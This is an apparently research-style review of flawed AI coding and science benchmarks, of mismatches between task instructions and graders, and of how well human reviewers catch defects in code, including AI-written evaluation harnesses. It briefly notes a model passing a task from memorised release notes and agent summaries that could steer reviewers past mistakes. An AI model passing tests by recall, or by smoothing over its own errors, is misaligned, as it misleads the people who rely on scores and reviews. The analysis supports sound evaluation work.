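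The experts who reviewed ScienceAgentBench answered several questions about each task, while a larger review of SWE-bench, organised by OpenAI in 2024, concentrated on whether the instruction and tests agreed. In SWE-bench, the instruction is a bug report from an open-source project, the reference solution is the fix that the project accepted, and the tests come with that fix. Developers wrote all three for colleagues who could ask questions, rather than for a benchmark.

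OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them rated each task independently, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% failed the screening, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

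One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has a test that is a sensible check on the accepted fix but is nearly impossible to pass from the bug report alone. A user reported that the library ignored an option called `copy`. The accepted fix made the library warn that the option was out of date, and the test required the exact wording of that warning, including the version in which the option would be removed. The developers had settled the wording in a discussion the model cannot see.

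Faults remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and a further team rechecked any issue they raised. They found material faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task in pylint, a code checker, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never gives.
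- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests check all of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one. The true share could be higher than 16%, because the second review left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong answers.

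It isn't certain why the second review caught what the first had missed. It had twice as many reviewers per task, but the model's failures probably helped more, because OpenAI could see from them where to look. To judge from reading alone whether a test is too strict, a reviewer has to imagine valid solutions other than the one shown, and a model's 64 attempts at the task provide some of these.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. After a further audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Mismatches between instruction and grader are common in other benchmarks too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found such a mismatch in 57% of those 28.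 *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a defect as a gap between the prompt and what the tests require.

### Why authors miss these defects

Tu and colleagues attribute the defects to two habits of mind. The first is solution fixation, a concept from Jansson and Smith's 1991 work on designers, in which an author who has built one solution stops noticing that it involved choices. The second is the curse of knowledge, from a 1989 economics study by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people struggle to imagine what a reader who lacks their knowledge would understand. An author who has adjusted for sex in the reference solution may regard the adjustment as part of the question and so leave it out of the instruction. The order of work in ScienceAgentBench would encourage this, since the students wrote each instruction after finishing the solution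 and the grader.

The explanation is plausible, but BenchGuard's results do not test it. It fits the sex adjustment and the discarded samples well, though the wrong file name could just as easily be left over from an earlier draft. The experts missed the SMILES error simply because nobody had shown them the grader.

If fixation is the cause, the best person to check an instruction is someone who has never seen the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to repairing SWE-Bench Pro. After one engineer had corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text. The correction went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion, because an engineer who is missing a requirement will probably fail the test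 for it. But it adds only one way of solving the task, and a grader that accepts both this program and the reference solution may still reject a third. The method also takes a lot of labor. The 23 engineers on the project spent 404 hours, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of those, the main defect was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instruction did not state.

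### When an AI writes the task

An AI that writes an evaluation may produce the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment in one session. It may not share a human author's bad habits, because it hasn't spent months on a solution that it must then put out of mind, and each new session starts with no memory of the last one.

AI-written graders show a similar fault. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 tasks and asked for a grader for each task. The researchers then ran the graders on 4,993 solutions whose correct verdicts they knew. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones.

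In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions in the hidden set used that lookup, so the grader rejected them all. The model had tested its grader before submitting it, but its sample solution also omitted the lookup, so the test could not expose the mistake. As in the human case, the author's check relied on the author's assumption. The cause must be somewhat different, though, because the models in this experiment never saw a reference solution to fixate on.

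The results in *D3-Gym* also count against a simple version of the theory that model-written graders are too narrow because the model fixates on the reference solution. The paper compared the verdicts of graders that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 50 scientific tasks with those of graders written by doctoral students. When the model worked in one step from the instruction and the reference solution, its graders accepted none of the correct solutions. When it first wrote a plan and could see the reference solution's output, they accepted 66.1%. When it planned without that output, they again accepted none. If the model were fixating on the reference, seeing the output should have made its graders narrower. More likely, the model needed the output to know what form an answer takes.

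Neither experiment covers an AI that writes all four parts and then checks them against one another. Such an AI might produce fewer contradictions, because the same model would choose the file name in both the instruction and the solution. But if it misunderstands the request, it will probably carry the misunderstanding into every part. BenchGuard looks mainly for disagreement between the parts, so it would be less likely to catch the error. A separate session of the same model might not help much either if it tends to make the same assumptions.

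### What a person has to decide

Suppose the team wants to know whether a model can compute the average order value, and the sales table has one row for each item sold instead of one for each order. The hidden table contains the amounts 40.00, 47.30 and 57.00. If the first two items belong to the same order, the orders are worth 87.30 and 57.00, and the average order value is 72.15. But the instruction specifies the mean of the "amount" column, which is 48.10. The reference solution prints that value and the grader checks for it, so all three agree, but the task tests whether the model can compute the average amount per item instead of the average order value.

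A model could notice that a task does not fit an evaluation's purpose if someone told it what the purpose was. But the people who will use the score decide that purpose, and it may not be written anywhere in the harness. In ScienceAgentBench, the subject experts missed a wrong file name, but they had three tasks removed because the tasks did not represent real work in their fields. Comparing the instruction with the code would not have revealed this problem.

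Whether missing information is a defect also depends on the evaluation's purpose. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions short, because scientists don't spell out every step when they ask for an analysis. If an evaluation tests whether a model can follow a given method, the instruction should mention the adjustment for sex. If it tests statistical judgement, the omission may be the point of the task, and the grader should then accept every analysis that a competent statistician would defend.

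Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair to a mismatched instruction and grader because the repair can change what the task evaluates. Moussa and colleagues, for example, fixed the drug task by changing the instruction to require names. They could instead have kept SMILES and changed the grader to match, but the model would then have had to write molecular structures correctly. Dan and colleagues required their engineers to state in the instruction any behaviour that the tests check, without revealing how the reference solution achieves it. They discarded a task when a test checked how the reference solution happened to be written, since a fair instruction would have given the answer away.

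A task can also stop measuring the intended skill when the models change. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. For a model with that memory, passing the task is weak evidence of programming skill. A team that reuses old tasks therefore needs someone to reconsider what those tasks measure each time the team tests a newer model.

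## How many defects human code reviewers find

A team that relies on people to read its harness needs to know their detection rate, which is the share of defects in the code that a reviewer finds. Many published figures on code review measure something else, such as the share of comments that are about defects. Suppose a change to the sales harness contains 10 defects. One reviewer leaves 20 comments, of which 4 point to real defects and 16 concern names, layout and style. The detection rate is 40%, but only 20% of the comments are about defects. A second reviewer who leaves 5 comments and finds the same 4 defects also has a detection rate of 40%, but 80% of that reviewer's comments are about defects.

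Researchers can easily count reviewers' comments and, with some judgement about what a defect is, the defects they find. The share of defects found is harder to measure because nobody knows how many defects real code contains. Researchers either estimate the total or add defects on purpose, called seeded defects, and count how many of those the reviewers find. The main studies cover ordinary commercial and open-source software, nearly all of it written by people.

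### Formal inspections

Systematic measurement began with the method that Fagan (1976) described at IBM in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four people inspects a program's design first and its code later. Each member studies the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, explains the code aloud piece by piece while the others look for errors. A moderator, preferably from another project, keeps them from discussing how to fix the errors.

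Fagan calculated the detection rate of inspections by dividing the errors they found by the total in the product beforehand, estimated as those errors plus any that turned up later. At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a COBOL program with 4,439 statements found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers' own tests found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the detection rate was 38 out of 46, or 82%. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

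Both figures probably overstate what a single reading of the code finds, which may well be all that an AI-written harness gets. The totals include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and each figure combines the design inspection with the code inspection. If every error had been present at both inspections, two equally good readings would each need to catch only 58% of the errors to reach 82% together, or 42% to reach two thirds.

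About half of the errors found in the Aetna inspections were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic rather than wrong logic. This is encouraging because the worst grading fault in Farrag's audit also came from a missing line, which left the assertions uncalled. But inspectors using Fagan's method have the design documents and checklists, with items such as whether the program explicitly tests its default values. A reviewer who receives only a pull request has to notice omissions without either.

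Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested which parts of the method matter. They ran 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies on a compiler for telephone-switch software, in units of about 300 lines. For each unit they chose at random whether one, two or four people would review it, whether a second team would repeat the review, and whether the code's author would fix the known defects between the two reviews. None of these choices significantly changed the number of defects found per thousand lines. However, they stopped assigning a lone reviewer in a single session after seven inspections because they judged it ineffective. That is thin evidence, but a single session with a lone reviewer is the arrangement closest to an ordinary pull request with one approver.

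Porter and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate for the Lucent experiment because they couldn't work out how many defects were present. One possible method was capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. If one reviewer finds 6 defects, another finds 5, and 3 are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The method assumes that reviewers work independently and that all defects are about equally easy to find. At Lucent, the reviewers often found completely different defects, which is a bad sign because each had missed everything the other found. The formula would then have required dividing by zero, so the team did not use it.

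In the Lucent records, the number of comments is also a poor measure of the number of defects. Of the issues recorded in meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Counting them all as defects would have overstated the number of defects more than fivefold. Of the issues that individual reviewers had written down before the meetings, only 13% were true defects.

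The meetings themselves may have mattered, since reviewers first found about 30% of the defects there. But an earlier study of design inspections by Votta, one of the same researchers, put this share at about 5%. Most teams now review without a meeting, and how much they lose by this depends on which figure is more accurate.

### Reading speed and the Cisco study

The common advice to review a few hundred lines at a time comes largely from Smart Bear Software, which sells code review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is the company's own summary of a study at Cisco, where 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers used his company's product. The company advises reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, to stay below 400 to 500 lines an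 hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

In the study, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear attributes this to less effective reviewing, which is plausible, but large changes may also contain more repetitive or relocated code and so have fewer defects per line to find. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 per review, so some must have been very large.

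Smart Bear also interprets defect density in opposite ways. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers, who found hardly any defects. Here the company takes the low density as a good sign, arguing that authors find their own mistakes while explaining the code. It rejected the possibility that the notes had made the reviewers less careful after examining 300 of these reviews and finding that reviewers had argued with the notes in many of them. The summary gives no counts from that examination. Without knowing how many defects were present, nobody can tell from the density alone which explanation is right.

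Other published speeds vary widely. The right-hand column below applies each one to 3,700 lines, the size of the harness that Gilda and Gilda described:

| Setting | Lines per hour | Hours for 3,700 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code, reading alone | 125 | 30 |
| Fagan, systems code, group meeting | 150 | 25 |
| Fagan, Aetna program, reading alone | 709 | 5 |
| Fagan, Aetna program, group meeting | 539 | 7 |
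| Porter and colleagues, customary limit of 300 lines in two hours | 150 | 25 |
| AgileConnection, advised maximum | 400–500 | 7–9 |

The Aetna inspectors read four to six times faster than IBM's systems programmers and still had the higher detection rate, so reading speed alone can't explain the difference. Aetna's code was probably easier. In an evaluation harness, a ten-line grader that compares two numbers resembles the Aetna program, while the shared code that starts containers, enforces time limits and recovers from crashes is closer to systems programming. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer reads that shared code more than three times as fast as IBM's systems programmers read theirs.

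Claims about the ideal size of a change also need care. *Modern Code Review*, an online course text, cites a study of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of all defects were detected in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This describes where reviewers found defects, and it could be true even if they missed most of the defects in those changes, as long as they found fewer elsewhere.

### What modern code review delivers

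Modern code review, the kind done on pull requests, is informal and usually involves only one or two colleagues. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from it with what they got. Of 873 programmers surveyed, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 78 (14%) of the 570 review comments the study classified were about defects. Most of those 78 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement, and only five were about security. Another 29% of the 570 comments suggested improvements to code that already worked.

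The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out bugs that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed without replying. A more recent figure is similar, though. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) discarded trivial and rejected comments, then sampled 8,639 discussion threads from popular open-source projects to build a benchmark for AI reviewers. A language model screened the threads and kept 865, about 10%, as reports of real bugs.

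*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) examined the changes that programmers made to their code during review, which are a better measure of what reviewing achieves. Of more than 30 projects that said they reviewed their code, only two reviewed every change, so the study used those two: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Of the more than 1,400 changes classified, about three quarters made the code easier to maintain without affecting what it did, for example by correcting a comment or renaming a variable. The share that altered what the program did ranged from 19% to 31% across the three samples.

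That small share still works out to between one and two functional changes per task on average, although a few large tasks account for many of them, and in two of the samples more than half of the tasks needed no change. Correcting even one wrong condition per pull request would be useful to a harness team. The study can't show how many functional defects the reviewers missed, so the low proportion of functional fixes could mean either that they overlooked some or that the code had few.

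Counting comments would have given different results for the same reviews. Code authors and reviewers discarded 7% to 35% of the comments without changing anything, and 10% to 22% of the changes were not prompted by a comment. ConQAT's developers explained that authors often notice further problems themselves once a reviewer has sent the code back, so review can remove defects that no reviewer saw.

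### Why reviewers miss defects

Reviewers miss defects partly because they get tired. Fagan observed that an inspection team finds fewer errors after about two hours and recovers after a period of different work, so he set a limit of two two-hour sessions a day. An AI agent can submit a complete harness with dozens of similar graders in a single pull request, and the reviewer will probably be tired of the pattern before reaching the grader that departs from it.

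The order of files can affect whether reviewers find a defect, even in a short review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a change to an online shop's code, with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the participants. One defect was in a discount that the code's documentation said should give 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The condition began `membershipLevel > 2`, which left out level 2. The odds of finding this defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first.

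Odds are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it. If half of the reviewers would find it in the first file, 64% lower odds mean that about 26% would find it in the last. If 80% would find it in the first, 59% would find it in the last.

The other seeded defect was a missing `break` statement, which made the program double the shipping cost for British customers. Its position had no measurable effect on whether reviewers found it, possibly because every neighbouring branch ended in `break`, so the omission was visible in the code itself. Reviewers could find the discount error only by comparing the condition with the documentation. Mismatches between a grader and its instruction are like the discount error, since finding them also requires comparing the two.

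File order also matters outside the laboratory. In 219,476 pull requests from open-source Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines added and other differences. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a folder called `tests`, where many benchmarks keep their graders, comes near the end. Reviewers also tend to comment less on test files in general, a habit that is reasonable for tests that only support a product but not for tests that decide the score. An author can partly correct for this by telling the reviewer which file to read first.

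Missing context is harder to fix. Reviewers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that their greatest difficulty was understanding the change, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to uncover subtle defects. Reviewers who didn't know the files commented on obvious errors and formatting instead. One senior developer had seen colleagues comment on formatting while overlooking security problems.

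Reviewers often fill gaps in their understanding by talking to the author, which the Microsoft interviewees did in person for 20% to 40% of their reviews. That works less well if an AI wrote the harness and the person who submitted it can't explain why a line is there. Bacchelli and Bird warn that when a change's author is the only expert on the code, nobody else is qualified to review it. AI-written code may have no human expert. Checking a grader also takes knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which answers a specialist would accept. Even that knowledge isn't always enough, since the experts on ScienceAgentBench approved faulty tasks.

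Some defects are not visible in any single file. To find one, a reviewer has to remember an assumption while reading hundreds of lines to reach the code that contradicts it. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and others in which reviewers with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, found more defects spread across different parts of the code. Working memory made little difference for other defects.

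Harness defects are probably hardest to catch in review when they lie between two parts of the code. Several of the worst known faults were of this kind, including the uncalled assertions in Farrag and the client-server mismatch in Gilda and Gilda. Pull requests make such defects harder to spot because the review tool shows the changed lines, while the line they contradict may be in a file that nobody touched. Fregnan's team deliberately minimized connections between distant files, so reviewers of a real harness face a harder task than the study's participants did.

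Notes that accompany the code can also narrow a reviewer's search. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, seeded 48 issues in twelve small Java and Python programs and had 29 experienced developers carry out 72 reviews. In some reviews the developers worked unaided, and in others they started from a review by ChatGPT. With ChatGPT's review, they mostly looked at the places it mentioned, and they reported more minor issues than without it but no more serious ones. Even when the supplied review correctly described every seeded issue, they saved no time, because they had to check each point against the code.

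The result somewhat supports the explanation that Smart Bear rejected, that an author's notes make reviewers less careful. The two situations differ, since an author's note explains the code and a review criticises it. But a coding agent usually writes a fluent summary of its own change, and a reviewer who only checks that the code matches the summary will miss whatever the agent misunderstood.

### Applying the figures to a harness

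None of these experiments asked people to review a grader or an evaluation harness, whether written by a person or by an AI. Fagan's and Porter's inspectors read commercial programs, Fregnan's participants read code for an online shop, and Tufano's read small programs such as a maze generator and a to-do list, chosen because they need no special knowledge. The causes of missed defects should also apply to evaluation code, because they depend on how people read, but the percentages are much less likely to apply. A lone reviewer of intricate shared code, with one hour and no design document, probably would not find the two thirds of defects that IBM's teams found with two rounds of inspection.

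Even a high detection rate leaves a considerable risk of missed defects in code that affects every score. Aetna's program had 46 known errors per thousand statements before inspection, and Smart Bear expects at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code. At that density, 100 lines of aggregation code would contain about five defects. If a reviewer has an independent 82% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is 0.82⁵, or 37%. With a detection rate of two thirds, it is 13%. Some of the remaining defects would be harmless, and AI-written code may have a different defect density, but one approving review is still weak evidence that the aggregation is correct.

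Fagan's formula would also overstate the detection rate if a team applied it to its own harness. The formula relies on later testing and users to reveal the defects that inspectors missed, but people who use a benchmark score can seldom detect them. Suppose reviewers find 8 defects in a harness, testing finds 2 more, and another 10 shift scores by a few points without anyone questioning them. The formula would give a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate would be 40%.

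Seeded defects avoid this problem because the team knows how many it planted, but the measured rate applies only to defects of the same kinds. Tufano and colleagues left out bugs that crash the program, reasoning that a developer would rarely submit such code for review. A harness team could likewise plant faults that leave the score believable, such as the "on error" branch in the sales harness.

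## How reviewers judge code they know or believe an AI wrote

The inspection and review experiments described so far mostly used human-written code. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote a grader may read it differently, and could trust it too much or too little. The experiments on this question all use ordinary software, not evaluation harnesses.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias means checking an automated system's output too little. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, notably by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. It covers errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's output although it is wrong, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

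Both errors can happen in a review of the sales harness. If the agent that wrote the aggregation code describes the "on error" branch as protection against broken machines, a human reviewer who approves the branch because of that description makes an error of commission. If an AI reviewer lists two badly named variables in the same pull request, a human reviewer who has the names fixed and looks no further makes an error of omission.

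*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives similar examples from programming: a duplicated routine that the reviewer accepts, and a missing test that nobody notices. Errors of omission are the greater worry for a harness because some of its worst faults are missing lines of code.

Too little trust also causes errors. A suspicious reviewer may reject a correct fix to a grader, so the original bug keeps distorting scores.

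### What practitioners say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as cautious. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each of them matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they start with less trust in an AI-written change, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving one. Other answers differed as follows:

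| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make me pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, and more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it. If reviewers really work this way, they read an AI's harness code more carefully than a colleague's. A reviewer who reasoned through the critical cases of the sales task would think of a blank amount, and might then notice that the hidden table has no blank amounts.

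These answers are self-reported, and asking about both kinds of author side by side encourages respondents to contrast them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another questionnaire study, acknowledges that some of its questions deliberately mentioned low-effort AI contributions. It lists automation bias among the topics that still need controlled and field studies.

### Experiments with labels

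In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four short pieces of code and varied only what the engineers were told about the author. A sentence in the description said whether the author had used AI to help generate the code, and a job title identified the author as a junior or a very senior engineer.

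In the Microsoft study, the AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code, ratings of its author or the number of comments. The author's rated competence was 0.03 lower with the label on a standardised scale, a difference within the margin of error. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, by Gai and others, found a penalty equivalent to about 0.28 on this scale, but it came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves. Of the Microsoft participants, 97.8% used AI to write code.

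Participants rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior engineer had supposedly written it. This could affect reviews of harness code, because an agent's change often arrives under the name of the person who submitted it. A reviewer may then rate the code more highly because of that person's standing, even if the person has barely read it.

Three of the four pieces of code contained seeded bugs, but Butler and colleagues report ratings and comment counts, not the share of bugs found. Some participants left no comments on code with seeded bugs, so the team began to require at least one. It is also unclear how many people noticed the AI label. Among the reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code was labeled as written using AI, and 7 of 236 did when it was labeled as written without AI.

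Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a much more visible label. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Human programmers had written all the code before ChatGPT was released, but highlighted comments attributed some passages to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

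Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one passage of six lines, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, and on a more complex one of 25 lines it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes jumped the same distance from one point to the next with or without the label. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough.

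That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. A reviewer who read a passage twice at the same pace would spend longer looking at it, but their eyes would make jumps of the same length, and most people would call that reading more thorough. The label also came with a prompt, which 14 participants said they used, and some went back and forth between it and the code. Some of the extra time may therefore have been spent comparing the code with the prompt that specified it, which is how a reviewer finds a mismatch between a grader and its instruction.

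It is unknown whether the extra time helped, because the team did not count how many of the planted faults each person found. It also told participants that it would not assess their performance. However, the team cites earlier work in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs.

For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people from a university, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code that GitHub's assistant Copilot had written. The code had 12 bugs. The half of the participants who knew that Copilot wrote the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average (about seven), compared with 44.6% (about five) for the other half. Of the 14 people in that second group, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code.

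This is the best evidence that telling people that an AI wrote the code helps them, but it is weak, because a difference this size between two groups of 14 only just reaches statistical significance. The informed group also used Copilot more during the repairs, which may explain some of its advantage. And the participants were repairing code they could run and edit, which is easier to check than a pull request that a reviewer only reads.

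### Experiments with security patches

Two further experiments show that an authorship label can change a reviewer's decision, at least among students. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 79 students and 14 professionals four real security flaws in Java programs. For each flaw, participants chose between two patches, both written by language models. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their choice.

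Participants switched from their chosen patch to the other one in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when the researchers attributed their choice to a language model, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when the researchers attributed it to a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Every patch had passed its tests and a manual check, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, but it shows that some students based their choice on who they thought wrote the patch.

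A label can also make people trust a tool too much. In Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, 72 Master's students judged patches from automated repair tools, which are older programs that search for a code change that makes the tests pass. The students picked one patch for each of seven flaws. They were then told that one tool specialised in security, which was true for one group and false for the other.

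In both groups, many students switched to the "security" tool's patches, whether or not the patches were correct. Among students who had received true information, 36 switches went from one wrong patch to another and 17 went from a correct patch to a wrong one. The 36 are weak evidence, because two of the flaws had only wrong patches to choose from, but the 17 are clear errors of commission. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one flaw in seven, so its speciality was a poor reason to trust it.

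The students also judged patches poorly before they saw the label. Papotti and colleagues report that the students recognised 43% of the wrong patches as wrong, although the paper's table of individual answers gives about 67%. In the same table, the students called 56% of the correct patches wrong. They seem to have been suspicious of patches in general and to have had only a limited ability to tell bad ones from good.

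The two labels had opposite effects. Students moved away from a source they distrusted and towards one that sounded expert. An "AI-written" label on a grader could therefore make one reviewer more careful and another less so, depending on how much each trusts AI. Khojah and colleagues found signs of this in interviews, where reviewers with more trust in AI said they checked its code mainly for style and consistency, while those with less trust concentrated on its logic. Reviewers with more trust would be more likely to approve a grader that is neat but wrong.

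### The gap between reports and behaviour

In the survey, the share of reviewers who said they would block an uncertain change more than doubled when the author was an AI. In the Microsoft experiment, similar information had no measurable effect. One explanation is that survey respondents described how they would like to review code rather than how they do.

The eye-tracking study gives this some support, since its participants misjudged their own behaviour. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved over it the same way as over the rest. Others said they had treated all code alike but gave the labelled passages extra attention. A team cannot learn how carefully people read its AI-written harness code by asking them.

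The survey and the experiments also covered different situations, which may explain as much of the gap. Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that an AI had substantially produced, where it may be unclear whether anyone understands the code. The Microsoft label described a named engineer who had used AI as an aid and was still responsible for the result. The reviewers were also reading short snippets, and their judgments had no consequences, so they had little reason to ask who would maintain the code. A reviewer could honestly give the cautious answers in the survey and still ignore the label in the experiment.

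Evidence from real projects is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. Some teams may review carefully while others approve changes with little scrutiny, or the same team may do both. The extra rounds could also be a response to worse code.

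### Complexity and the acceptance of wrong code

In the largest experiment on accepting wrong code, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change that included a proposed revision, a small edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let people accept these edits with one click. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others, the surrounding code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to either a person or an AI.

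The study distinguished two mistakes: accepting an incorrect revision (over-compliance) and rejecting a correct one (under-compliance). Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The study found no statistically supported effect of the label, and no supported evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

The study found no label effect, but it could have missed a small one. If the groups were equal, each combination of label and complexity had about 96 people, and only some of them would have seen an incorrect revision.

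If reviewers accept a wrong edit about as often when they think a person wrote it as when they think an AI did, special trust in machines is not the cause. They more likely accept it because checking complex code takes effort and a finished answer is at hand. In that case, simplifying the code or giving reviewers less to check would help, and warning them about AI would achieve little.

In the sales harness, a reviewer can check the comparison on the grader's last line in their head. The code that repeats trials, catches errors and decides which runs count is harder to check because the reviewer has to follow several paths at once. If an agent offers a one-click edit to each, this experiment suggests that reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong edit to the harder code.

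### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Of these studies, the experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes closest to testing for omission errors. Developers looked for seeded issues with or without a review by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews described 42% of the seeded issues on average. Reviewers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked unaided.

Reviewers who had ChatGPT's review should probably have found more issues. If they had searched as well as unaided reviewers and found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. This is an upper estimate, because ChatGPT and the reviewers may have found the same easy issues. But the narrowed search described earlier probably contributed to the shortfall too. Over 24 reviews in each condition, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371.

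Reviewers who were given ChatGPT's issues still did some searching of their own. On average, they kept about 7 of those issues and added nearly 5 others, for a total of 11.8, compared with 7.7 for unaided reviewers. The share of seeded issues found did not change, but a manager who saw only the totals would conclude that the AI had made the reviews about 50% more productive.

One issue ChatGPT missed was that a program for converting decimal numbers used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal output. The error is serious, but the line otherwise looks normal, and a reviewer who has just received a long list of other problems has less reason to examine it.

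Errors of commission, where reviewers accept false points from the AI, are harder to judge from this experiment. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, but Tufano and colleagues did not count how many of those were false. Two outside developers rated the extra issues ChatGPT raised as less severe than the seeded ones, averaging 1.6 against 2.2 on a three-point scale. Accepting a trivial point wastes the time of the code's author but seldom breaks anything. Starting from an AI's review did not make reviewers more confident, so there was no sign of false reassurance.

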